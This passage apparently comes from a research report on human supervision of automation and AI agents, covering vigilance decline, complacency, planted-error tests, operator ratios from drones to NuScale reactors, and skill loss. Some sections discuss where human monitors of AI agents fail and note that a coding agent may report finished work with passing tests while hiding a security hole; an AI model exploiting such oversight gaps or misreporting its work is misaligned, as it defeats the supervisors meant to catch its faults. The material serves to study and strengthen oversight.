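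Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity losses shouldn't be dismissed altogether. They also point to lapses, in which a person stops attending and responds to nothing for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for lapses, they found evidence of lapses and no longer found evidence of a sensitivity loss. A supervisor who has a lapse needs something to bring their attention back to the screen, because being more willing to report problems won't help while they aren't looking.

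All of these causes probably operate at once, in proportions that depend on the job, so regulators have weak grounds for setting one maximum watch length for every kind of supervisor. They have much stronger grounds for testing performance late in a watch, with false alarms included.

### Complacency about automation

In the clock test, people look for a signal themselves, whereas supervisors of AI agents often watch an automated system that checks for problems and have to notice when it fails.

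Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for the other.

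After about 20 minutes, people working with the routine whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Its steady performance encouraged them to stop checking. When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared, and people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was.

This complicates the boredom theory's implication that supervisors should have more to do. Extra work may keep a person awake, but it also competes with checking the automation. A drone pilot watching one map has less reason to neglect monitoring than a developer writing a document while three agents run.

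Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a faulty automated aid, are related because both involve attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. According to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), Skitka and colleagues found omission rates of 55% and commission rates close to 100% among people using very reliable aids. Such high rates probably depend on the events the experimenters staged, so they are a poor guide to how often supervisors err in general.

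Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. People learn from each uneventful hour with a reliable system that checking it is a waste of time, so ordinary practice can strengthen the habit of not checking. Telling them to stay alert does not give them more time to check, and their other tasks still produce visible results, while checking rarely does.

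Checking less can be reasonable, because someone with several jobs should spend less time on the one that seldom needs attention. But the right amount of checking depends on how often the automation fails and how bad the failure would be, and supervisors rarely have good evidence about either. A standard could specify how often they must check, so that they do not have to infer it from a lucky period without failures.

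### People checking AI output

Recent work on AI systems finds similar behaviour, though some of the causes differ. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, people said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they trusted the AI or when they were short of time, which is partly a sensible use of attention. But some also described checking without thinking about the content, such as noting that an agent had finished or that an application ran. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several noticed the problem only when an output looked wrong, so plausible errors gave them no warning.

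Paying attention is not always enough to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed hidden defects because their checks were too generic. A code reviewer can pay close attention and still miss a defect by running the wrong test, whereas anyone who looks at the pointer in the clock test at the right moment can see it skip.

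Explanations from the AI do not reliably prevent overreliance either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Teams did no better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and stated confidence.

The older findings about attention probably apply to users who approve an agent's requests without reading them. But good performance on a vigilance test would show only that a person stays alert, not that they could find a fault in a database migration.

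### Laboratory results and real jobs

Critics can fairly object that a blank clock face is unlike any real job. Most participants have little practice and nothing at stake. Teichner, who had sat through such experiments himself, suspected that people's motivation dropped with each session. He also noted that performance declines more often on simple tasks than on complicated ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised for several hundred trials until detection became automatic. Their performance then held steady throughout the watch.

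Some evidence from workplaces supports the opposite view. Research on sustained attention began because trained observers with every reason to pay attention were missing submarines. Klein and Feltmate also describe a 1970s review by Swets of about 30 studies, roughly half of them industrial. The studies consistently showed that people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter over time.

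A smaller decline does not necessarily mean good detection. In Adams's experiments with many sources, people hardly got worse over several hours, but they missed many signals from the start. Signals may also be rarer in real jobs than in the laboratory. The clock's pointer skipped a step dozens of times in two hours, while a serious fault in a mature fleet might appear once a month. The low-prevalence effect would then be stronger at work, making faults harder to detect. The laboratory figure of 10 points is evidence that long watches carry a risk, but a poor estimate of its size in any particular control room.

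### Breaks, second observers and planted errors

Rest breaks are the simplest and best-tested remedy for declining attention. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees, who watched a ring of lamps for one that failed to light in its turn. In one experiment, 20 people watched for 90 minutes without stopping, and another 20 rested outside the booth for 10 minutes after each half hour. The rested group's performance stayed high and almost constant, while the other group's declined markedly. The result was much the same whether signals came 24 times an hour or six.

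Shorter pauses can help too. In another experiment, which Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people watched for 30 minutes, took a break, and were still less sensitive in the next 10 minutes than in their first 10.

Breaks increase the number of staff needed. If supervisors work for 30 minutes and then rest for 10, each is at the desk three-quarters of the time, so an operator that needs 12 supervisors on watch must employ 16 per shift. Rotation might be cheaper, since people could do other useful work while away from the screen. None of these experiments tested that, however, and a supervisor who rotates from one set of alerts to another may not rest at all. Existing legal limits on time at a control position also have to define what counts as a break.

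Bergum and Lehr found two other measures that worked about as well as rest: supervision by an officer, and having two people watch together and discuss what they saw. Pairs kept their combined detection high for the full 90 minutes, but much of this may reflect a second chance to catch each signal. If each person independently catches 70% of signals, together they will catch 91%. When partners sat together but could not discuss signals, individuals did not do significantly better than people working alone. Their scores were strongly correlated with their partner's, which suggests that who sits with whom matters. Two reviewers with similar habits may together catch much less than 91%.

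Performance feedback is also promising. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Real work seldom provides such feedback, because people can't be told about errors that no one noticed.

Planted errors could supply it. In airport baggage screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tells screeners whether they found them. This measures detection even where real weapons almost never appear, and it should also make screeners expect weapons more often. In the earlier model, adding 100 planted harmful actions to 1,000 real ones would raise the harmful share from 1% to 10%. The reviewer would then catch 46% of the real harmful actions instead of 10%, but would have a tenth more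 actions to review and would raise about 18 false alarms instead of perhaps one. Real reviewers would probably shift less than this, but the Baddeley and Colquhoun experiment supports a shift in the same direction. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more when signals became rare, so planting errors in bursts might be enough.

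Bergum and Lehr tested adding up to 12 false signals an hour to keep participants stimulated, and this was not among their three most effective measures. But the experiment is a weak test of the airport method, because participants could tell the false signals from real ones and so had no reason to expect more real ones.

For software agents, a planted error has to look real but do no damage if the reviewer approves it. A planted command to delete a database, for example, would have to be blocked from running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes a similar test for the agents themselves, such as asking one to summarise a deliberately deleted file and seeing whether it admits that it can't. It also proposes training users to recognise when their attention is flagging. Planted errors seem a safer choice for a standard than this training, because they can catch lapses that the supervisor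 never notices.

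## Simulator studies of one operator controlling many machines

In a simulator, researchers can change the number of machines per person while keeping the job the same, and can stage emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to study in real operations. They have done this with military drones, hospital heart monitors, automated cars and nuclear reactors. The number of machines or patients one person could manage ranged from a single drone to about 40 patients, mainly because these jobs leave different amounts of work to the person.

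### Drones

In 2008, Cummings and Mitchell cited simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, tried to explain this range. For each of several studies, they took the largest number of vehicles that people had controlled effectively and estimated how much of the work software did. Software handled the basic steering in every study, but the studies differed in who planned routes and who made mission decisions, such as which target to attack.

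| Machines | Route planning | Mission decisions | Most per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, basic controls | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software, with approval | Person | 2 |
| Drones in studies by Ruff and colleagues | Software, with approval or a veto | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offers options or asks for approval | 5 |
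| Search munitions | Software alone | Software, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Software, with a veto | None | 11 |
| Cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with approval | 12 |

Capacity rose with automation. But the munitions and missiles fly fast and never come back, which leaves little time or fuel for an operator to intervene, so part of the difference between four and 12 comes from the job rather than better software. A permitted ratio like Zipline's 100 to one does not contradict these results, because delivery drone pilots choose no targets and the aircraft plan their own routes.

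The comparison is rough because Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation after the fact to studies designed for other purposes, and because most of those studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

More automation did not always help. Ruff and colleagues had people control up to four drones, and compared software that waited for approval with software that acted unless the person vetoed its decision. People performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when the software waited for approval. Yet Cummings and Mitchell found that letting software act unless vetoed could improve performance in scheduling and carrying out tasks.

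The pace of work may explain both results. Approving each action keeps people informed but takes time, and Cummings and colleagues report that performance can fall dramatically as workload rises when people work this way. A veto saves time but works only if the person spots a mistake before the time runs out. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto its decisions. The system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people, although confusing displays and poor training also contributed.

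The estimate of five combat drones came from an experiment combined with a model that accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays. The model predicted the best performance with two to four drones and a significant decline beyond about five. Operators did well under low workload regardless of the software they used, but worse under high workload, so the limit of five applies only to one kind of mission at one pace.

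Dunlap and colleagues tested four, six and eight combat drones per operator and limited their final design to four. The drones proposed targets and routes, usually correctly, and operators began to accept the proposals automatically. At higher levels of automation, operators hit more things that were not targets.

*FleetScape* (2026) found a similar problem with awareness. Pilots used a three-dimensional display of drones inspecting buildings, with three fleet sizes, the smallest being five drones. The study measured three levels of situation awareness: noticing what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Pilots with the larger fleets did worse on all three when asked about the state of the drones, but results for overall mission progress were mixed. A pilot may therefore know roughly how far an inspection has got but not notice that a drone has lost satellite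 positioning.

### Patients on heart monitors

In many hospitals, staff called monitor watchers follow the heart traces of patients elsewhere in the building and alert a nurse when something looks wrong. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) reports a randomised trial of how many patients one watcher can follow. The researchers assigned 42 technicians and nurses to monitor 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The traces came from real patients, except for one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. Participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would at work.

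Response times rose with the number of patients. Watchers with 48 patients failed significantly more often than any other group to report the fibrillation within 20 seconds. AHRQ, a US health research agency, cites a study in which detection slowed significantly when one person monitored more than 40 patients.

Hospitals shouldn't treat 40 patients per watcher as a proven safe limit. The trial tested nothing between 40 and 48, and each group had only about eight people, too few to reveal modest differences between the smaller loads. Each watcher also faced only one cardiac arrest, and someone who copes with one arrest among 40 patients might still miss the second of two among 24.

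A prompt report also does little good if nobody reaches the patient. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, staged arrhythmias in six working units at three hospitals. They timed monitor watchers in 62 simulations and unit staff in 128. Units with on-site monitoring stations responded faster than those with remote ones, and responses slowed as nurses' perceived workload rose. Surprisingly, messages sent through an intermediary got a faster response than direct calls from watchers to nurses. Experience made no difference to response times.

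Segall and colleagues could not fully separate these factors from other differences between hospitals, but their results are a reason to count the people who act on alerts, as well as those who watch for them, when setting a ratio. A robotaxi company with plenty of remote assistants may still leave a car blocking a junction if it has too few people to go and move it.

### Automated cars and remote airport towers

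Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people guide automated cars through simulated roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. Participants used three interfaces in turn. With one they chose between paths that the software suggested, with another they placed a series of points for the car to follow, and with the third they drew the path with a mouse.

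Participants could deal with several cars at once, but their performance got worse. They resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw paths, probably because drawing takes so many steps. At the default zoom, each car needed at least ten drawn inputs, compared with three when participants chose suggested paths. Four cars therefore needed at least 40 inputs in two minutes, or one every three seconds, instead of 12. The number of cars one person can handle can vary greatly with the interface.

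The software could handle seven requests at once, but the researchers stopped at four because four were already highly demanding in early tests. They also left out video delay, which would make a real assistant's job harder.

Four simultaneous requests may come from a fleet of any size, so this is not evidence for a ratio of four cars per person. Colley and colleagues describe a project in which 15 people each monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five events. Even with so few events, participants said they lacked the information to take control properly and were unsure when the truck could take over again.

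*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) examined how additional duties affect remote assistants. The extra work did not slow participants' reactions to a new notification, but they took longer to complete the task, even though the tasks were simple and they had practised them. A company that measures only how quickly its assistants answer a request would miss this delay. The researchers favour having someone else handle jobs such as talking to passengers.

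In European trials of remote towers, where cameras replace the view from the window, one controller has served two or three small airports at once. The controller can often hold a departure at one airport while an aircraft lands at another, whereas a hospital monitor watcher cannot postpone either of two cardiac arrests. But airports differ in their runways and procedures, so the controller has to keep track of which rules apply to which screen.

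### NuScale's control room

The best-documented case of using tests to set the ratio of operators to machines comes from nuclear power. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which operators run up to 12 small reactors, called modules, from one control room. US staffing rules did not cover more than two reactors per control room. They also required a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would have meant up to 12 people. In 2015 NuScale proposed six operators for the whole plant, and later reduced this to three.

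NuScale (2021) published its case for three operators together with the safety evaluation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. The case starts from the reactor design, in which passive safety systems handle, without any action by the crew, every accident that the plant must by law be designed to withstand. Only two human actions are important, both in much rarer accidents in which several safety systems fail. In the most urgent of these, the crew has about 90 minutes to prevent core damage by adding water.

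NuScale first tested the six-person crew in August 2016. Two crews each went through three scenarios in a replica of the control room. The tests took two weeks, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the NRC audited one of them. Both crews met all the criteria. In May 2019 NuScale ran three new scenarios with two crews of three.

The 2019 tests had to show that a crew could complete the most demanding tasks on time, without excessive workload and with an accurate understanding of the plant. In one scenario, the reactor core was damaged whatever the crew did. In another, a severe accident in one module coincided with problems in a second. In the third, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to follow the manual shutdown procedure for each, but without time pressure.

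The crews completed every task that had a time limit, with time to spare. The only unfinished task was an administrative one that a crew dropped to deal with a reactor. Participants rated their workload on a scale of 0 to 100, and the averages for the three positions were between 13 and 21. The highest single rating, 80, came from a supervisor in the scenario that the crew could not win. Scores on questions about the state of the plant ranged from 90% to 100%.

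The participants were well prepared, with 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator for an earlier test, and another 34 hours of training before this one. Only three of the 20 events in the test scenarios had come up in those 34 hours.

In May 2021 the NRC accepted three licensed operators as the minimum for up to 12 modules, provided at least two hold a senior licence. It also agreed that the crew did not need a shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training whom the NRC had required at US plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most of the advisor's tasks duplicated those of the control room supervisor, and the second senior operator could check the supervisor's decisions.

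The approval came with conditions:

- The plant must need no human action in the accidents it is designed to withstand.
- A single operator must be able to carry out both important actions from the control room.
- The displays must link alarms directly to the right procedures.
- Operators' training must cover a list of subjects, including how to limit core damage.

NuScale's tests also assumed that other staff would direct refuelling, fight fires and call outside agencies in an emergency. A plant owner who changes any of these assumptions must assess the effect on workload before using the plan. The owner must still obtain an exemption from the normal rules, with the plan as the technical basis for the request. During the review, NuScale was planning more powerful modules. NRC staff could not know whether these modules would create new work for operators, so they relied on the conditions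 to require a new assessment in that case.

The simulator evidence is fairly thin, and the reactor's design did more to justify the ratio than the crews' performance did. Two crews of three people completed six runs. If the runs were independent, a crew that failed 39% of such scenarios would still have about a one-in-20 chance of passing all six. NuScale did not test crews of two, so nobody knows how close three is to the limit. All three operators were in the control room throughout, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC accepted this because two people could begin to stabilise the plant and, in most accidents, nobody needed to act at all.

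### Why the numbers differ

NuScale's ratio is four reactors per operator, while some monitor watchers followed 40 patients, even though a watcher has 20 seconds to respond and a reactor crew may have 90 minutes. The ratios probably differ because an event can create more work for a reactor crew, which may have to follow manual shutdown procedures for 12 modules, than for a watcher, who only has to recognise a dangerous rhythm and report it. Potential harm also matters, since a regulator will want a larger margin for a reactor than for a delivery drone.

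Machines are also easier to supervise if they are alike. NuScale's modules share one design and one set of displays, and the cars in the roadworks study all had the same problem. Cummings and colleagues found almost no experiments with mixed fleets, and suggested that variety might limit an operator more than the number of vehicles does. A person who supervises five kinds of machine has to remember how each kind normally behaves. But identical machines are also more likely to fail together, as NuScale recognised when it wrote a scenario that affected every module. A fleet of identical agents may therefore be easy to supervise most of the time but impossible to supervise when they all fail at once.

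The studies treated simultaneous emergencies differently. The roadworks study made every request coincide, while the hospital trial staged one arrest per session. Colley and colleagues note that other researchers have asked how many extra operators a fleet's remaining vehicles need when one vehicle suddenly requires a person's full attention. If that person supervises ten vehicles, either someone else must take over the other nine or all nine must be able to wait. A company should test that handover when it sets its ratio of vehicles to operators.

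### Whether operators notice overload

Few of these studies found a point at which performance suddenly collapsed. People watching patient monitors got slower as their patient load grew, and the jump in missed targets at 48 patients depended partly on where the researchers had set the target. Managers who wait for an obvious breakdown may therefore set the ratio too high.

Operators seem to notice when they are too busy, so asking them how they are coping is worthwhile and takes little effort. In *FleetScape*, as pilots' workload ratings rose, both their ratings of their own awareness and their measured awareness of the drones fell. NuScale's supervisors reported high stress in the scenario designed to cause it.

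But a supervisor who can tell when they are busy may still miss a mistake. Dunlap's participants had little reason to feel overloaded when they accepted a wrong target, because accepting was the easiest thing to do. That arrangement might have scored well on a workload questionnaire. It is safer to compare the workload supervisors report with the number of faults they catch.

### What simulators leave out

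People in a simulator know that something will go wrong soon. The hospital trial's four-hour sessions were long for an experiment, but a monitor watcher may go weeks between cardiac arrests. NuScale measured low workload during the busiest events it could devise, and most shifts at a real plant would be much quieter. Its tests are good evidence that three people can handle a crisis they expect, but they provide little evidence that the same people would still be paying attention after six uneventful months.

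Participants also have no commercial reason to keep a machine running. A remote assistant in an experiment can stop a car without annoying a passenger or a manager. At work, the same person may hesitate to stop a car, or may take on more cars because a colleague is ill. NuScale's plan allows a crew to fall below its minimum size for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, but the tests did not include a crew of two.

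Simulations contain only the failures that someone thought of. NuScale tried to limit its own influence by selecting tasks at random from a list of demanding ones. In 2016 it also included a large-scale loss of control systems that its engineers did not think could happen. This is good practice, but the list still came from people who knew the design and its expected faults.

Segall and colleagues staged emergencies during real shifts, which removes some of the artificiality because staff have their usual workload and distractions. This is harder to do with a reactor or a car in traffic, where the test itself could cause an accident.

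### Lessons for software agents

Most of the emergencies in these studies produced a recognisable signal. Fibrillation changes the trace on the screen, a car stuck at roadworks sends a request, and a failing reactor sets off alarms. Researchers could time the person's response from that signal. A coding agent that introduces a security hole may report that it has finished and that all tests pass, so there is no signal to time from. The numbers of drones, patients or reactors per person are therefore weak evidence of how many such agents a developer can supervise.

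The closest match to supervising AI agents is Dunlap's experiment, in which the machines made proposals that were usually right and gave no warning when they were wrong. A comparable test with software agents would have people supervise two, four or eight of them, plant faults that trigger no alert, and count both detections and false alarms. In some sessions, the same fault should appear in several agents' work, as might happen when the agents are copies of one model.

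NuScale's conditions are easier to apply to AI agents than its ratio is. A company could approve a number of agents per developer for a particular model, kind of task and set of permissions, and test again when any of these changes. It could also arrange the work so that nobody has to act quickly, which is the reactor's main advantage. For example, an agent that edits a private copy of a database can wait until someone has time to read its changes. If the company gives that agent access to the live database, the tested ratio no longer applies.

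## Evidence on selection, training and loss of skill

A supervision ratio tested with well-trained people applies only to people with similar training. The NuScale operators had more than 400 hours of teaching and practice before they ran 12 simulated reactors in crews of three, and three beginners might have failed.

A supervisor may need to operate the machine by hand, know the field it works in, and judge when the automation is wrong. Someone can have one of these skills without the others. A hobbyist may fly a drone well but know nothing about airspace, and a good programmer may still accept a bad plan from a coding agent. Much of the research on pilots measured how well they flew by hand, which jobs like those at Wing no longer require.

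### Pilots and video-game players

*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) tested 60 professional pilots, private pilots and video-game players as supervisors of a simulated cargo drone. Each person made 21 decisions about whether to rely on the automation or intervene, at three levels of danger, and rated their confidence.

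Professional pilots and gamers were the most confident. As danger rose, people in general became less accurate, and their confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether they were right. The gamers' confidence remained a consistent indicator, and they were less overconfident. All three groups were more confident when they left a decision to the drone than when they intervened.

This experiment measured judgement about automation and did not test hand control. Well-judged confidence is useful because a supervisor who knows when they are unsure can ask for help. But someone can judge their own accuracy correctly and still be wrong 40% of the time, so the result doesn't show that gamers could replace pilots. The study also had no group of complete novices.

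Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues (2022) found in *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload* that gaming experience predicted both performance and workload in simulated search and rescue missions. People choose whether to play games, so the link may reflect the abilities of those who enjoy them rather than an effect of playing. Flying experience may help people judge automation. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, an ability that may stop distrust of one drone from spreading to the rest.

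According to Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, the US Air Force was short of drone operators, began training enlisted airmen, and stopped requiring drone pilots to train first on conventional aircraft. Wheatcroft and colleagues report that it also adopted aptitude requirements and a special syllabus for trainees with little or no flying experience. The policy is weak evidence that flying experience is unnecessary, because the shortage gave the Air Force a strong reason to drop the requirement whether or not the experience was useful.

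Other US services disagree about whether drone operators need to have flown crewed aircraft. Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021) reviewed 88 works for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Annotated Bibliography (1990–2019)*. They describe research suggesting that hand skills learned in a cockpit could even interfere with those needed for a drone, and conclude that this needs more testing. Drone operators appear to need less hand and foot coordination than other pilots, but similar knowledge of aerodynamics and aircraft systems.

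### Selection tests

Most of the research that Torrence and colleagues reviewed lists useful skills, such as setting priorities and keeping track of a situation, without specifying how much of each is enough. The US Army requires its drone operators to reach a minimum score on one aptitude scale, but the reviewers did not know whether this requirement prevents accidents.

They also describe a study of three years of performance ratings for drone pilots. Aptitudes such as perceptual speed were related to ratings in the first year, but over the full three years only two personality traits, conscientiousness and neuroticism, predicted performance. Perhaps aptitude mainly helps people learn the job, and the differences shrink once everyone has learned it. The ratings are also limited, because a manager who has never seen an operator face a serious failure can't rate how well they would handle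 one. An entrance test may therefore be a poor way to certify supervisors, even if it is a reasonable way to choose trainees.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even a good test shows only what someone can do on the day they take it. Automation can later erode the abilities that its supervisor needs, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants.

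Designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers don't know how to automate, including taking over when the system fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. When experienced operators adjust a process, they make few changes and the process moves smoothly to the new level. Inexperienced operators overcorrect, and the process swings around the target. After a long period of watching, a formerly experienced operator may make the same mistakes and struggle to tell whether a fault or their own actions are causing the swings. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

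Knowledge fades as well. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it, but a supervisor facing a sudden emergency may not have that time.

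A company installs automation because it makes some decisions better than a person, and then gives a person the sole job of checking those decisions. The person cannot repeat the calculations fast enough and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge described this kind of job, which gives people responsibility but no chance to maintain their skills, as "very boring but very responsible".

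The most reliable systems may require the most training, because their supervisors get little practice in handling failures. Suppose 60 supervisors share a fleet that has 180 serious failures a year, so each handles about three a year. If better software cuts the failures to 18, the fleet is safer, but each supervisor handles only about one every three years.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a person must take over quickly. She recommended that the system shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. A drone that can land safely by itself therefore requires less skill from its supervisor. A robotaxi assistant who answers questions all day stays practiced at ordinary requests but may lose the ability to handle rare ones.

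### Skill loss among airline pilots

Airline pilots are a useful test of this argument because they learn to fly by hand and then rely heavily on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' hand control was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had trained in this older method, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the correct heading after aborting the landing.

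The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would normally warn of a fault. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but had more trouble dealing with it. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked another altimeter and seven of the 11 who did. When every airspeed reading was wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. A test that only checks whether supervisors notice a fault would miss these problems.

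Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounts for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that navigation skills fade when pilots stop following what the automation does. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the correlation whether inattention caused the loss of skill.

The study tested each pilot only once, so it did not measure how well they performed before they came to rely on automation. In an earlier experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-control skill but became significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. Because they stopped flying altogether, the experiment measured the effect of disuse,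 of which automation is only one possible cause.

Other studies found a greater loss of hand-flying skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres and found that their performance was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

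These results differ partly because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured average deviation from the approach path. Hand control may become less precise well before it becomes dangerous. For remote supervisors who never steer, the losses in navigation and diagnosis matter more. Both sets of results support asking about recent practice as well as years of experience, as some licensing rules do.

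### Endoscopists after routine AI use

Evidence about AI specifically comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

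The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

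This result is worrying but does not prove that AI caused the decline. All four centres introduced the software, so the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The patients also differed somewhat in age and sex. The researchers adjusted for this, but Zhou (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025) thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

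A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
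| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after AI. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three of the doctors who started with lower detection rates performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

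Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary change in how doctors searched. If so, they would need to change how they work with AI rather than relearn the skill. However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm. Its experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

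So far, there is little support here for Bainbridge's worry about later generations. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better than those who trained conventionally, but it covered only six doctors.

All these colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors find growths themselves. A supervisor of AI agents also has to recognise when the AI is wrong, and a doctor who is excellent at finding growths unaided might still fail to do that.

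### Training for automation failure

The evidence from pilots on whether practising failures helps is discouraging. In the study by Casner and colleagues, the seven pilots who said their regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the three failures no better than the other nine. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers suggest that airlines may have pilots practise only a few familiar failures, which would not prepare them for new ones.

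Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion from the limits of simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of investigating problems, using rare faults known to the trainer but not the trainee. To train someone who supervises a coding agent, a trainer could prepare several finished tasks, some containing a hidden fault that passes all the tests, and not reveal which ones.

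Bainbridge also warned against deliberately making automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry the same risk. Revealing each one afterwards, as airport screening systems do, should reduce that risk because supervisors can then tell staged failures from real ones.

General lessons about AI may not stop people from following a model's wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled. People can also fail to use good advice. In another trial Sánchez cites, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Training therefore needs to address both errors, with practice on correct and incorrect outputs.

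Regular work without automation has better support. Bainbridge suggested some hands-on control in every shift, and *Flying the Needles* found evidence that recent practice helps. But the Polish doctors regularly did colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. Feedback may explain the difference, because a pilot who drifts off course can see it on the instruments, while a doctor who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out. Unaided work is probably more useful when someone checks the result.

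Organisations can also discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's data monitoring. Developers whose managers track their output have a similar reason to avoid writing code by hand.

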